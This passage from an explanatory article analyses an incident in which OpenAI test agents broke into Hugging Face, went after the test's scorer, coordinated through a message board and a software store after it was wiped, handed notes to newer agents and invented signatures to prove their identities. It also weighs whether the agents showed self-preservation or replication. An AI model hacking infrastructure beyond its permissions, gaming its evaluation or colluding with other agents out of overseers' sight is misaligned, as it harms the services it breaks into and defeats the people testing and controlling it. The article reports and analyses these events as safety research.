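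People disagree about whether to call this going rogue. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* emphasises that OpenAI's security failed to keep the agents inside the experiment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model forming malicious goals of its own. The records support him, because the agents took an aim that came from the test and pursued it much too far. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 were after the scorer or information about it.

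It is hard to see a wish to survive in what the agents did, because some agreed to ruin their own chances, or to end their runs early, so that the others could learn something. Their shared effort could still outlast its members. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. But they were all working on the same test, so the incident can't show whether agents would keep an aim from one task to the next.

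It shows even less about replication. The agents recruited one another, but OpenAI had launched them, and recruiting an agent that is already running doesn't create a new one. They ran on OpenAI's computers with fixed budgets. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and the next day Hugging Face locked out the rest. They belong somewhere near the third row of the table, though they were far from superhuman.

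Stopping the agents was easier than stopping the behaviour. OpenAI had already found agents misusing the software store and wiped it on 6 July, but new agents were sending messages through it again two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced the habit, since agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. If so, a later copy of the same model would start with the same habit, even if it had no information about the others.

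The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. Defense One (2026) quotes the company as saying that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is OpenAI's own figure, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a product with very many users. If one run in a hundred misbehaved in testing, a hundredfold reduction would still leave a hundred cases in every million runs in ordinary use.

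Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They learned that a later group of agents had found the old message board after 13 July and started using a system of digital signatures that the first group had invented to prove their identities.
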